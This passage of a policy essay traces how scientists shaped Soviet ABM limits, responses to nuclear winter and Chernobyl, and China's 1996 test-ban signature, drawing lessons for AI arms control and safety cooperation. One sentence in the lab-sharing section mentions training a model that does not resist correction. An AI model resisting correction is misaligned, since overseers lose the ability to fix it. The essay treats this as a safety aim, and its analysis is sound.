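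Rani thinks these two possibilities are about equally likely. If Soviet technical advisers had all become pessimistic about ABMs, the leaders would have accepted limits even without the warning about stability, for the sake of an agreement. If some advisers were still optimistic, as Evangelista believes, the warning was probably decisive. The two are harder to separate because Soviet strategy also changed during the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis towards making sure that the country could retaliate. The argument against ABMs makes much more sense to a government that plans to retaliate. Much of the pressure for that change in strategy came from the Soviet military, not from scientists.

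The scientists most likely made the idea of limiting missile defence respectable in Moscow before the leaders had a strong reason to want it. When the American programme and the failures of the Soviet defence system gave them that reason, the leaders already had a proposal and people who could explain it. The scientists did not convert the Politburo, but they may have brought an agreement years sooner.

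### Why this limit was easier than most

By the time the two sides negotiated, neither was far ahead. Evangelista puts this rough parity first among the conditions that helped American and Soviet scientists to cooperate. It greatly weakened Kosygin's complaint, because the Soviet Union now had about as many missiles as the United States and no longer had to fear that a limit would keep it behind. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), the American brief for selling the deal, shows the effect on Washington, stating that the Soviet Union was in full production of missiles and ABMs and that the United States could not compete with it in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978.

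Each side could also check on the other without sending inspectors. Satellites could photograph ABM launch sites and the huge radars that guided the interceptors. The radars took years to build, so neither country could secretly set up a national defence in a few weeks. For this reason the treaty restricted radars as well as interceptors, and it forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites. The scientists in Moscow had seen that the choice of limit mattered. Wiesner thought that counting launchers was the only workable method, since nobody could judge a missile's quality from outside, and Rathjens warned that even counting would get harder as missiles became smaller and mobile.

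Each government also gave up little that it still wanted. Moscow kept the defence of its capital, and the system Washington gave up would, by the 1972 brief's own account, have been limited in any case. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have tended to serve several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty could appeal to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. Both governments still faced an assurance problem, but it was mild because satellites could monitor compliance and the stakes were low.

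Evangelista doubts that the lesson carries over easily to China, even for nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and fell further behind from the 1970s, whereas China's has been growing relative to America's, so Beijing feels less pressure to save money by stopping a race. Soviet leaders respected their scientists and gave them unusual access to themselves, and it is unclear whether Chinese leaders do the same, or could follow scientific advice if the security establishment opposed it. Chinese and American experts are also in contact far more often than Soviet and American experts were during the Cold War, so a meeting of scientists, including today's meetings about AI, is less special than the breakfast at Udaipur.

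## Nuclear winter and Chernobyl, 1983–1987: warnings of catastrophe and Soviet policy

In the autumn of 1983, American and Soviet scientists warned that a large nuclear attack could freeze the attacker's own country, even if nobody fired back. Stalin had received no such warning about the atomic bomb. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later said the forecast had spurred him to act. But Soviet military plans didn't visibly change when the country's leaders first heard it. By the time Gorbachev signed a major arms treaty, he had also lived through the nuclear disaster at Chernobyl.

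### The forecast

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight after a nuclear war. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated how cold it would get. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for a Sunday magazine, Sagan (1983) explained that the method grew out of work on volcanoes. Members of the team had calculated how much the dust from a big eruption should cool the Earth, usually a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed well with measurements.

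That December, the five published their scientific paper, also called *Nuclear winter*, in *Science*. They estimated how much smoke and dust a war would produce and how high it would rise, worked out how much sunlight would still get through, and used that to calculate the temperature on the ground. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures reached −15 to −25°C.

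The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment by several American intelligence agencies, describes the team's main scenario. Some 10,400 warheads explode with a combined force of 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it on cities and industry. The fires put 225 million tons of smoke into the air, and temperatures stay below freezing for about three months. The team also modeled a war of only 100 megatons, all on cities, and still found large effects, though it used different assumptions about smoke. Sagan suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) argued that removing the danger would mean cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

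The American calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over an average point on the Earth, so it left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center, included both, though crudely, in a three-dimensional model adapted from an old American one. Simulating one year of climate took them about 40 hours on a Soviet computer, while an American Cray would have needed about eight minutes.

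Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's model produced a fall of roughly 40°C over the United States, but much of that came from a mistake. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, a study funded by the Pentagon's nuclear agency, explains that they took their smoke and dust figures from the American team but treated the dust as if it absorbed light as strongly as smoke does. This was like assuming 1,000 million tons of smoke instead of 225 million. They also assumed a war twice as big. Soviet spokesmen nevertheless said that the two countries' scientists had confirmed the danger independently. The confirmation wasn't really independent, because two calculations that start from the same guesses about smoke will tend to agree even if the guesses are wrong.

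The forecasts soon became milder. Models that allowed for the oceans gave a drop of around 10°C instead of 30°C, and in 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague corrected the Soviet error. But the CIA noted that even if the early results were ten times too high, the remaining change could significantly damage crops in some areas. In 1990 *Climate and Smoke*, by the original team of Turco, Toon and colleagues, argued that the many corrections had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed relatively little.

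Research on nuclear winter faded after the 1980s, as Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) recounts, and revived in the 2000s. Scientists are still divided over how bad a nuclear winter would be, as Ross reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* in October 2025. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, found that the greatest uncertainties were about how fires would burn, how much soot they would produce and how people would respond. Its committee wanted researchers to compare their models systematically and, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, to focus less on extreme cases.

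### From the modellers to the Kremlin

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Academy of Sciences, was the main link between the scientists and the Soviet leadership. In May 1983 he launched the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. The American physicist Frank von Hippel says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei* that Velikhov was responding to President Reagan's speech on missile defence that March. The committee's original purpose, then, was to oppose American missile defence, and it took up nuclear winter a few months later.

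Soviet and American scientists met often over the next two years. A conference in Washington that began on 31 October 1983 included a television link to Moscow, and meetings followed in Tallinn, Leningrad and Moscow. The scientists built on exchange visits that climate researchers from both countries had been making under a 1972 agreement. *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (Pulitzer Center, 2016) describes this work as a rare area of cooperation between hostile governments.

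The cooperation had limits. In Washington, Sagan asked the Soviet scientists for data on dust from old Soviet atmospheric bomb tests, smoke from large Soviet fires, and which war scenarios they considered likely. In September 1984, according to Goure, Richard Turco of the American team complained that hardly any data had arrived in the eight months after the conference. The Soviet scientists could discuss a catastrophe with foreigners, but probably not their own country's war plans.

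Velikhov said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984. We have only his word for this, but the American agencies believed that the leaders had heard about nuclear winter. His account is also better evidence of direct access than historians have found for the scientists who argued against missile defence in the 1960s.

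His access improved when Gorbachev took over. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel recalls that the Americans had hoped the Soviet scientists were influential, but learned only then that Velikhov and another colleague, Roald Sagdeev, were advising Gorbachev. The sociologist Eglė Rindzevičiūtė goes further in *The power of systems*, arguing that the computer models Eastern and Western scientists built together helped change the Soviet Union from within.

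### Propaganda abroad, little change at home

The American agencies concluded in December 1984 that the Soviet government was interested in nuclear winter mainly for political purposes abroad. Soviet scientists told foreign audiences that the effects were certain and severe, but admitted in private that their work contained errors. Aleksandrov testified to the US Congress. The agencies believed the aim was to win over Western scientists, who would then help persuade their governments to cut weapons.

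The Soviet public heard much less. When scientists met in Leningrad in May 1984, the state news agency covered the meeting in detail in English, but neither of the main national newspapers mentioned it. Goure thinks one reason may have been fear that too much talk of this kind would "morally disarm our people".

Soviet citizens who spread the warning themselves could be prosecuted. The historian Paul Rubinson describes such cases in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014), an article reviewed by Knoblauch (2014). Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, publicised nuclear winter as a threat to both sides, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson argues that the government's refusal to inform people strengthened their belief that it did not care about them, and that the government became alarmed when dissidents used the theory to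 criticise Soviet as well as American policy.

Soviet leaders may have believed the warning even as they used it against a rival. Crutzen and Birks raised the idea of nuclear winter in 1982, before Soviet scientists began working on it, and the CIA mainly complained that the Soviet research borrowed almost everything from the United States. A British newspaper article nevertheless called the theory a hoax by Russian spies, according to il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*.

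A change in military planning would be better evidence of belief, but none was visible. The agencies predicted this because the science wasn't yet convincing and, more importantly, because Soviet leaders saw no sign that Washington was changing its own nuclear programmes in response. This is the assurance problem again. The agencies also expected Soviet officials to demand an exceptionally high, probably impossible, standard of proof, because the theory contradicted a strategy of massive early strikes. Larger food stocks would be one sign that the leaders were taking the theory seriously, since survivors might have to live for a year without a harvest. Goure found no public sign by mid-1986 that the theory had affected civil defence, strategy or the choice of targets.

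Both sources come from the American government, which had some reason to play down the theory, and the agencies admitted that they didn't know what Soviet leaders privately thought. The first detailed testimony came from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers around the end of the Cold War. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published the results. A Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. By 1981 the General Staff thought any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former member of the General Staff, said military analysts had discussed severe climate effects years before the American paper.

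If these memories are accurate, Soviet generals already feared most of what the forecast described. Yet the arsenal had kept growing. The former officers blamed the defence industry. They said it used its political power to build more weapons than the armed forces wanted, so the people who understood the danger didn't decide how many missiles to build. The Pentagon official who commissioned the interviews wasn't entirely convinced by this explanation.

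The same interviews include a case where an environmental warning did work on a Soviet ally. In the early 1980s, Fidel Castro urged Moscow to take a harder line against Washington and even suggested nuclear strikes. He stopped after Soviet officials explained what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba. Castro had no nuclear arsenal, though, so he could change his mind without giving anything up.

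The US government didn't change course either. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had to report to Congress on nuclear winter in March 1985, and *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) discussed it alongside deterrence, new weapons and missile defence. The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch also describes, argues that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to support deterrence and even missile defence. The forecast showed that *using* many nuclear weapons would be suicidal, and a government could consistently accept that and still keep its weapons to deter a war. In warnings about losing control of AI, by contrast, building the system could itself cause the disaster.

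### Gorbachev's testimony

The best-known evidence that nuclear winter changed Soviet policy is Gorbachev's September 2000 interview in Salon, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*. He said that models by Russian and American scientists had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us".

That statement is clear and comes from the person who made the decisions, but Gorbachev was speaking about fifteen years later, when he led an international environmental organisation. The interviewer had also asked him to compare the nuclear danger with the environmental one, so an answer about climate models suited the occasion. He didn't say which decision the models had influenced. Von Hippel made a more modest claim to Retro Report, that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter made him more concerned about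 nuclear war.

Gorbachev also gave a different reason for alarm, the size of the arsenals. In an interview with PBS, he described showing Margaret Thatcher a diagram in December 1984 to make the point that the two arsenals could destroy humanity many times over. It had 1,000 small squares, each standing for a thousandth of the world's nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists' claims about small nuclear wars may have influenced the diagram, but the case that there were too many weapons did not require a climate model.

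### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Gorbachev didn't speak about the accident on television until 14 May. He said the world's nuclear arsenals contained thousands of disasters far worse than this one, and proposed a system for warning other countries quickly about accidents.

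In an article for the twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes more than anything else. He said he could now picture much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do, and he cited experts who said that one large Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. Here too the occasion may have shaped his memory, since he had mentioned Chernobyl only in passing in the interview of 2000. But he had connected the accident with nuclear war within weeks, in his television address, whereas no comparable statement from 1983 or 1984 connects him with nuclear winter. Goure noticed that Soviet propaganda also changed after the accident, emphasising radiation more than climate.

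Chernobyl also changed international law quickly. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer, and governments adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later. The convention requires a country that has an accident to notify any state that the radiation could seriously affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The country must say when and where the accident happened and what is known about the release. This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

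The agency had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985, so diplomats had a text to work from, but they had lacked urgency before Chernobyl. The promise was also easy to make, because it required governments to share news and not to close any reactors, and Sweden had just shown that a large accident was hard to hide. The exchange of information about AI incidents that Bessent described in 2026 is a commitment of this kind.

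### Lining up the dates

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev extended the pause several times even though the United States kept testing, then ended it in February 1987. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The table lists these decisions alongside the warnings and Western analysts' later estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

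| Year | Warnings and changes of leader | Soviet arms policy | Soviet warheads (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | American and Soviet nuclear winter studies | Moscow walks out of missile talks (November) | 36,000 |
| 1984 | Velikhov reports briefing ministers | No visible change | 37,000 |
| 1985 | Gorbachev takes office (March) | Test pause begins (August) | 39,000 |
| 1986 | Chernobyl (April); milder climate forecasts | Plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 (January) | 40,000 |
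| 1987 | | Tests resume (February); missile treaty (December) | 39,000 |

Chernobyl can't have caused the test pause or the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, because both came before it. At most it strengthened Gorbachev's commitment to them and encouraged him to extend the pause. The nuclear winter warnings came early enough to have influenced everything in the table after 1983, but there was little progress on arms control for the first two years. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks three weeks after the Washington conference, because American missiles were arriving in Europe. By the time Gorbachev signed the treaty, scientists had already softened the most alarming predictions.

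The warhead numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The two countries together had more than 60,000 warheads in 1985, according to Lethal Heating's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), a repost of a *New Yorker* article. Factories deliver weapons that governments ordered years earlier, so a rising stockpile in 1985 doesn't prove that a new leader was unmoved. The 1987 treaty also covered only a small share of all warheads.

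The change of leader fits the timing of the Soviet policy shift better than either warning does. Gromyko and Ustinov apparently heard the same forecast from the same adviser and carried on as before. Gorbachev had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a weak economy, and he could accept an existing offer. Reagan had proposed scrapping medium-range missiles in 1981, and Moscow had refused. When asked why Moscow had changed its mind, the Soviet spokesman Gennady Gerasimov said in WGBH's *Interview with Gennady Gerasimov* (1987) that both sides had become wiser. Moscow also agreed to let American inspectors watch it destroy the missiles, so neither government had to rely on the other's word.

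Historians disagree about how much the nuclear winter theory mattered. Badash thinks it was plausible but did little to shape policy. Rubinson lists it among many causes of the end of the Cold War and says that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. Rubinson's view seems about right for Gorbachev, who already wanted to disarm and probably took the forecast as another reason to do it. There is little sign that it changed his predecessors' minds.

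## China and the nuclear test ban, 1980s–1996: outside experts and Chinese policy

On 29 July 1996 China exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nor test site, and a few hours later announced that it would stop testing. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call this the first time that China joined other countries in a verifiable cap on its own weapons. Chinese and American weapons scientists had by then been in contact for eight years, so the treaty is a good case for studying whether outsiders changed the Chinese leadership's views.

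A country can keep building a warhead it has already tested, but it can't be confident in a new design without exploding one. In the 1980s Chinese scientists were trying to make their warheads much smaller, and a test ban would have interrupted that work.

### The bomb-makers study arms control

China's weapons scientists at first regarded test bans as a trick. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground, and Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the chief organiser of China's bomb project, for a report. Zhu titled it "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam" and argued that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet tested in the atmosphere. He recommended learning to test underground as fast as possible, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history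 of the scientists' contacts.

In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, overruled the weapons programme and gave up atmospheric tests. This was a small concession, because China had conducted its last one in 1980. But Zhu and his colleagues saw that international politics could suddenly end their testing altogether, and they expected the United States to push for a complete ban once its own weapon designs were near their theoretical limit.

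That same year the physicist Deng Jiaxian, who was dying of cancer, called two colleagues to his hospital bed to write to the Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need tests and agree on a ban, so China should hurry. According to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a study of China's neutron bomb, they used personal connections to get the report straight to Deng Xiaoping, and the Central Committee approved it and paid for the tests.

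The plan to finish testing before a ban therefore came two years before the first meeting with the Americans. It also gave the Chinese scientists a reason to want such meetings, since they needed to know what to expect.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control and also advised China on building a particle accelerator. He used that connection to hold a seminar in Beijing on 23 May 1988. He and one American student, who took notes, met with about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The Chinese participants asked who funded his committee and whether governments listened to it. He said that private foundations funded it and that he couldn't be certain whether governments listened.

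Zhu stayed away, but the Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, an old friend of his, arranged a lunch at which Zhu promised Panofsky to do his best. Zhu then got permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, for a two-day meeting that October. He didn't attend that either, but his scientists reported to him every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say the next day. Although the meetings were nominally unofficial, Panofsky was in effect talking to the head of the weapons programme.

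At the October meeting the physicist Hu Side said he saw little value in a partial ban, which would allow only small tests. A hydrogen bomb contains a small nuclear explosive, the primary, that sets off the rest. Hu said the primary was the main problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so a 10-kiloton limit would hardly restrain them. Even a one-kiloton limit would permit useful experiments. He preferred that the superpowers cut their tests to between one and three a year. This was a serious technical argument, though it also suited China, which still had a lot of testing to do.

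Zhu's side formally became the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control in 1991, with Zhu as chairman. He had students trained in the physics of arms control, a new field in China. All the group's members worked for the government. Panofsky freely criticised American nuclear doctrine at the first seminar, but none of the Chinese participants directly questioned their own country's policy.

Zhu's own views may have changed. In California in October 1991, on his first visit to the United States since 1950, he said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons, and that the weapons' only purpose should be to deter others from using them. Wang considers this remarkable for a man who had spent his career building nuclear weapons. But his statement was close to China's official policy of never using them first, so it is hard to tell how much came from the meetings.

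The Foreign Ministry built up its own expertise more slowly. It created an arms control department only in autumn 1997, a year after China signed the treaty, and put Sha Zukang, who had negotiated the treaty, in charge. The department can't have caused the decision to sign, but its creation while the ministry was shrinking shows that Beijing took the subject seriously.

### The last tests and the signature

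The United States proposed a complete ban in 1992, as Zhu had expected, and he and his colleagues persuaded the government to begin another fast series of tests. On 5 October 1993 China both tested a weapon and promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994.

China carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, more than twice its usual rate. Some took place in July and August, months in which it had never tested before. Ray counts 11 tests from 1990 to 1996, which were most likely meant to develop smaller warheads for new long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

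In Geneva, China asked for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use to dig canals. Such an explosion could also test a weapon. Gill and Medeiros think this demand and China's objections on verification probably helped delay the talks while China continued testing. In early June 1996 Beijing announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards gave up its main objections.

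Officials in Beijing had argued over whether to sign. The weapons laboratories and their allies in the military didn't oppose a treaty in principle, but said that China was "not technically ready". The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, compared with China's 45 or so, and was paying for an elaborate programme to maintain its warheads without exploding them. If it also built missile defences, China's small force might no longer be able to retaliate. The Foreign Ministry answered that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a treaty would help to keep the peace that its economy needed. The leaders sided with the Foreign Ministry.

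China therefore gave up the chance to test further designs while it was still far behind. It also failed to get the other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, one of several disappointments Sha later listed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre.

China got more of what it wanted on when the treaty would take effect. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford CISAC report by Zou Yunhua, an officer on the Chinese delegation, China insisted that every state able to test should have to join first. The final text requires 44 named countries to ratify, and several never have. The treaty is therefore still not in force, and nobody can use its inspection rules to settle an accusation of secret testing.

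China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, since its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* suggests that Beijing may be waiting for Washington to ratify first. China's restraint rests mostly on the testing moratorium it announced in July 1996, which it could reverse more easily than it could leave a treaty in force.

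### Persuasion, image or a finished test programme

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has done the most to work out why China began to accept arms control limits. His 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation* distinguishes two kinds of policy change that look alike from outside. A government *learns* when it comes to see the world differently, for instance by deciding that an arms race makes it less safe, and *adapts* when it changes its tactics but keeps its old goals. Johnston found much more adaptation than learning in Chinese arms control up to that point.

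*Social States* (Johnston 2007) gives contact with foreigners a bigger role. It follows Chinese diplomats in several security institutions between 1980 and 2000 and describes three ways in which taking part might have changed what China did. Newcomers may copy how others behave, be convinced by an argument, or go along without being convinced, to win praise and avoid disgrace. Johnston calls the third social influence. He concludes that this growing contact led China to accept more limits on itself, and he explains its signing of the test ban mainly by social influence.

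There is good evidence that concern for its image influenced China's policy. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near Lop Nor, protested officially. When China stopped, its government said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 158 votes to 3, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. China had called for nuclear disarmament since 1964 and claimed to speak for the developing world, so joining them would have been embarrassing.

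Material pressure probably mattered less. Japan suspended its grants to China in 1995 over the tests, and some analysts think China cancelled a test that autumn as a result. But most Japanese aid came as cheap loans, which Japan never stopped. Gill and Medeiros think China's leaders had decided in principle to sign by 1993, so the loss of the grants could at most have affected the timing. Sha wrote in China Daily (2014) that Washington had also "exerted great pressure upon China".

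Sha also gave an example of persuasion inside the Chinese government. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed period. Sha had worked for years with the American envoy Thomas Graham towards a permanent extension, but when he reached New York for the conference, he found that Beijing had decided to support only 25 years. He told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that he got the decision reversed by pointing out that many developing countries had already sponsored the permanent extension and arguing that opposing them would be "politically wrong". He added that a 25-year limit would invite other countries to start preparing their own bombs.

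This is one man's account, 21 years later, of his own success. If it is right, years of contact convinced Sha, who then convinced Beijing with arguments about China's friends and interests, without asking anyone to trust the Americans.

The rival explanation is that China signed because it had finished its tests. The scientists had proposed in 1986 that China finish testing before it signed, and the government ended testing within hours of the last explosion. The tests also seem to have achieved their purpose. Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* finds that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested.

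China most likely stopped testing when it did because it had finished its test programme, and then signed the treaty, instead of just pausing, mainly because of its reputation. Concern for its image can't explain why it kept testing through two years of condemnation. But the finished programme doesn't fully explain why it signed, since the weapons scientists wanted more tests and lost the argument, and China could have stopped testing without signing anything or stayed outside the treaty as India did.

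The influence of the meetings with Panofsky's committee is less clear. Richard Garwin, an American physicist on the committee, counted China's signature of the test ban treaty among their important achievements. Panofsky claimed only that the meetings probably helped persuade China to stop defending peaceful nuclear explosions, and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But at the Geneva talks after that, China was still asking for peaceful explosions to be allowed. The Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with Panofsky about them, said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, not because of anything Panofsky said.

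The meetings clearly helped to create a group of people in China who understood arms control and had a professional interest in it. The same people used what they knew about foreign plans to get more tests done before the deadline. An expected limit gives a country that is behind a reason to hurry, and a proposal to restrict AI training from some future date could have the same effect.

### What happened to China's restraint

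China had about 200 nuclear warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, and the US government expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. These figures come from *The Bomb is Back* (2026), an essay by Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment. The United States has around 3,700 operational warheads. The test ban limits new warhead designs but not the number of warheads, so China can build up this quickly without breaking it.

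Zhao doubts that China's earlier restraint came from special wisdom about nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong kept the arsenal small because he saw no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", and Deng Xiaoping wanted the money for the economy. Now that China is rich, its military can have the capabilities it always wanted, including the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. Chinese officials used to criticise launch on warning because a false alarm could start a war.

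The arms-control experts have also lost much of their access. Zhu ran the weapons programme and could take an argument to China's top leaders. Zhao writes that many of China's nuclear policy experts no longer take part in the government's internal discussions. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, assured an international conference that launching on warning would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He apparently didn't know that the military was already working on launch on warning, so an American who convinced him of something that year would not have convinced the people responsible for it.

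China and the United States held official talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first in about five years. China suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. But in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had complained about China's reluctance long before these talks. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Frank Klotz, who oversaw the American stockpile under President Obama, as saying that China "does not appear the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its own weapons.

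In other writing for Carnegie, Zhao attributes this reluctance to a belief among many Chinese strategists that arms control is a way for the stronger side to lock in its lead. They don't expect fair terms from a country that can still hope to win, and they think Washington will accept coexistence only when the balance of power leaves it no choice. In the 2026 essay, he attributes a similar belief to Xi, that a stronger arsenal will stabilise relations with the United States. On this view, a weak China should build up its arsenal before negotiating.

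Zhu made much the same complaint in 1963, and Huawei's Xu Zhijun said something similar about AI in 2026, when he wanted Chinese developers to catch up before they thought about slowing down. China eventually signed the test ban, so catching up can end in an agreement. But it signed when it had enough for a small deterrent, and under Xi its idea of how much is enough has grown. Nobody outside the leadership knows how many warheads, or how good a model, would make Beijing feel secure enough to stop.

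### Helping a rival to be safe

Sharing safety technology requires less trust than agreeing to limit weapons, because neither side has to give up a weapon. American and Chinese weapons laboratories tried it in the 1990s. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), the State Department asked the Department of Energy in July 1994 to set up scientific exchanges. The main project was a joint demonstration of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material, so that nobody could steal it unnoticed.

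Both countries gained from the contact. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, earlier visitors to Lop Nor learned enough about the rock and tunnel depths to help Washington estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* suggests the hosts mostly wanted scientific respect after decades of work they could never publish.

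The exchanges ended in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and suggested that contacts between the laboratories had helped. Writing from one of the American laboratories, Di Capua (1999) replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that elaborate controls had protected secrets from the start. Some cooperation resumed under Obama, and in 2017 the two countries helped remove enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana. But China wanted an apology for the Cox Report before it would cooperate much further, and Congress refused.

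*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when such sharing succeeds by looking at American decisions about whether to help other nuclear powers, including rivals, prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. One example is the electronic lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without a code. The basic idea is easy to share, and in the early 1960s American officials talked about it in public, hoping that Moscow would copy it. Advanced locks are much harder to share because they are built into the weapon. To explain them, engineers have to work side by side, and they may reveal how the warhead works. Ding argues that scientists who already know each other well can find ways to share the useful part without revealing secrets. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s. China showed interest in the locks in the same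 decade, but Washington declined to share them at a time when its contacts with Chinese laboratories were newer and less extensive.

AI safety work probably divides in a similar way. Once a company publishes a test for dangerous behaviour, a Chinese laboratory can run it immediately. But to help that laboratory protect its models from theft, or train a model that doesn't resist correction, the company may have to show how its own models work. If Ding is right, the contacts needed for such help have to exist before anyone urgently needs them.

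Outside information has changed Chinese policy much more easily where there was no race. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began to publish hourly readings of PM2.5, particles fine enough to get deep into the lungs. Official Chinese reports left these particles out, which made the air look much cleaner. A vice-minister told foreign embassies in 2012 to stop publishing such data, but the readings had already spread online and angered residents. That year the government added PM2.5 to its national standards, and in January 2013 it began to publish live readings from 74 cities. Beijing's yearly average fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to about 30 in 2024. Most of this fall was due to the government's campaign against coal smoke and dirty factories, for which it had many reasons. In *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*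 (2022), Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze compared cities around the world before and after American embassies installed monitors, and estimated that the monitors reduced pollution by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. China's leaders could clean up Beijing's air without knowing what Washington would do, and they breathed that air themselves.

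## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western AI experts since 2023

The Chinese physicists who met Panofsky's committee in 1988 reported to Zhu Guangya, who ran China's nuclear weapons programme. None of the Chinese scientists who now warn of an AI catastrophe has similar authority over Chinese AI. But several advise the government, and since 2023 they and Western colleagues have called in signed statements for much stricter limits than Beijing has adopted.

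### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

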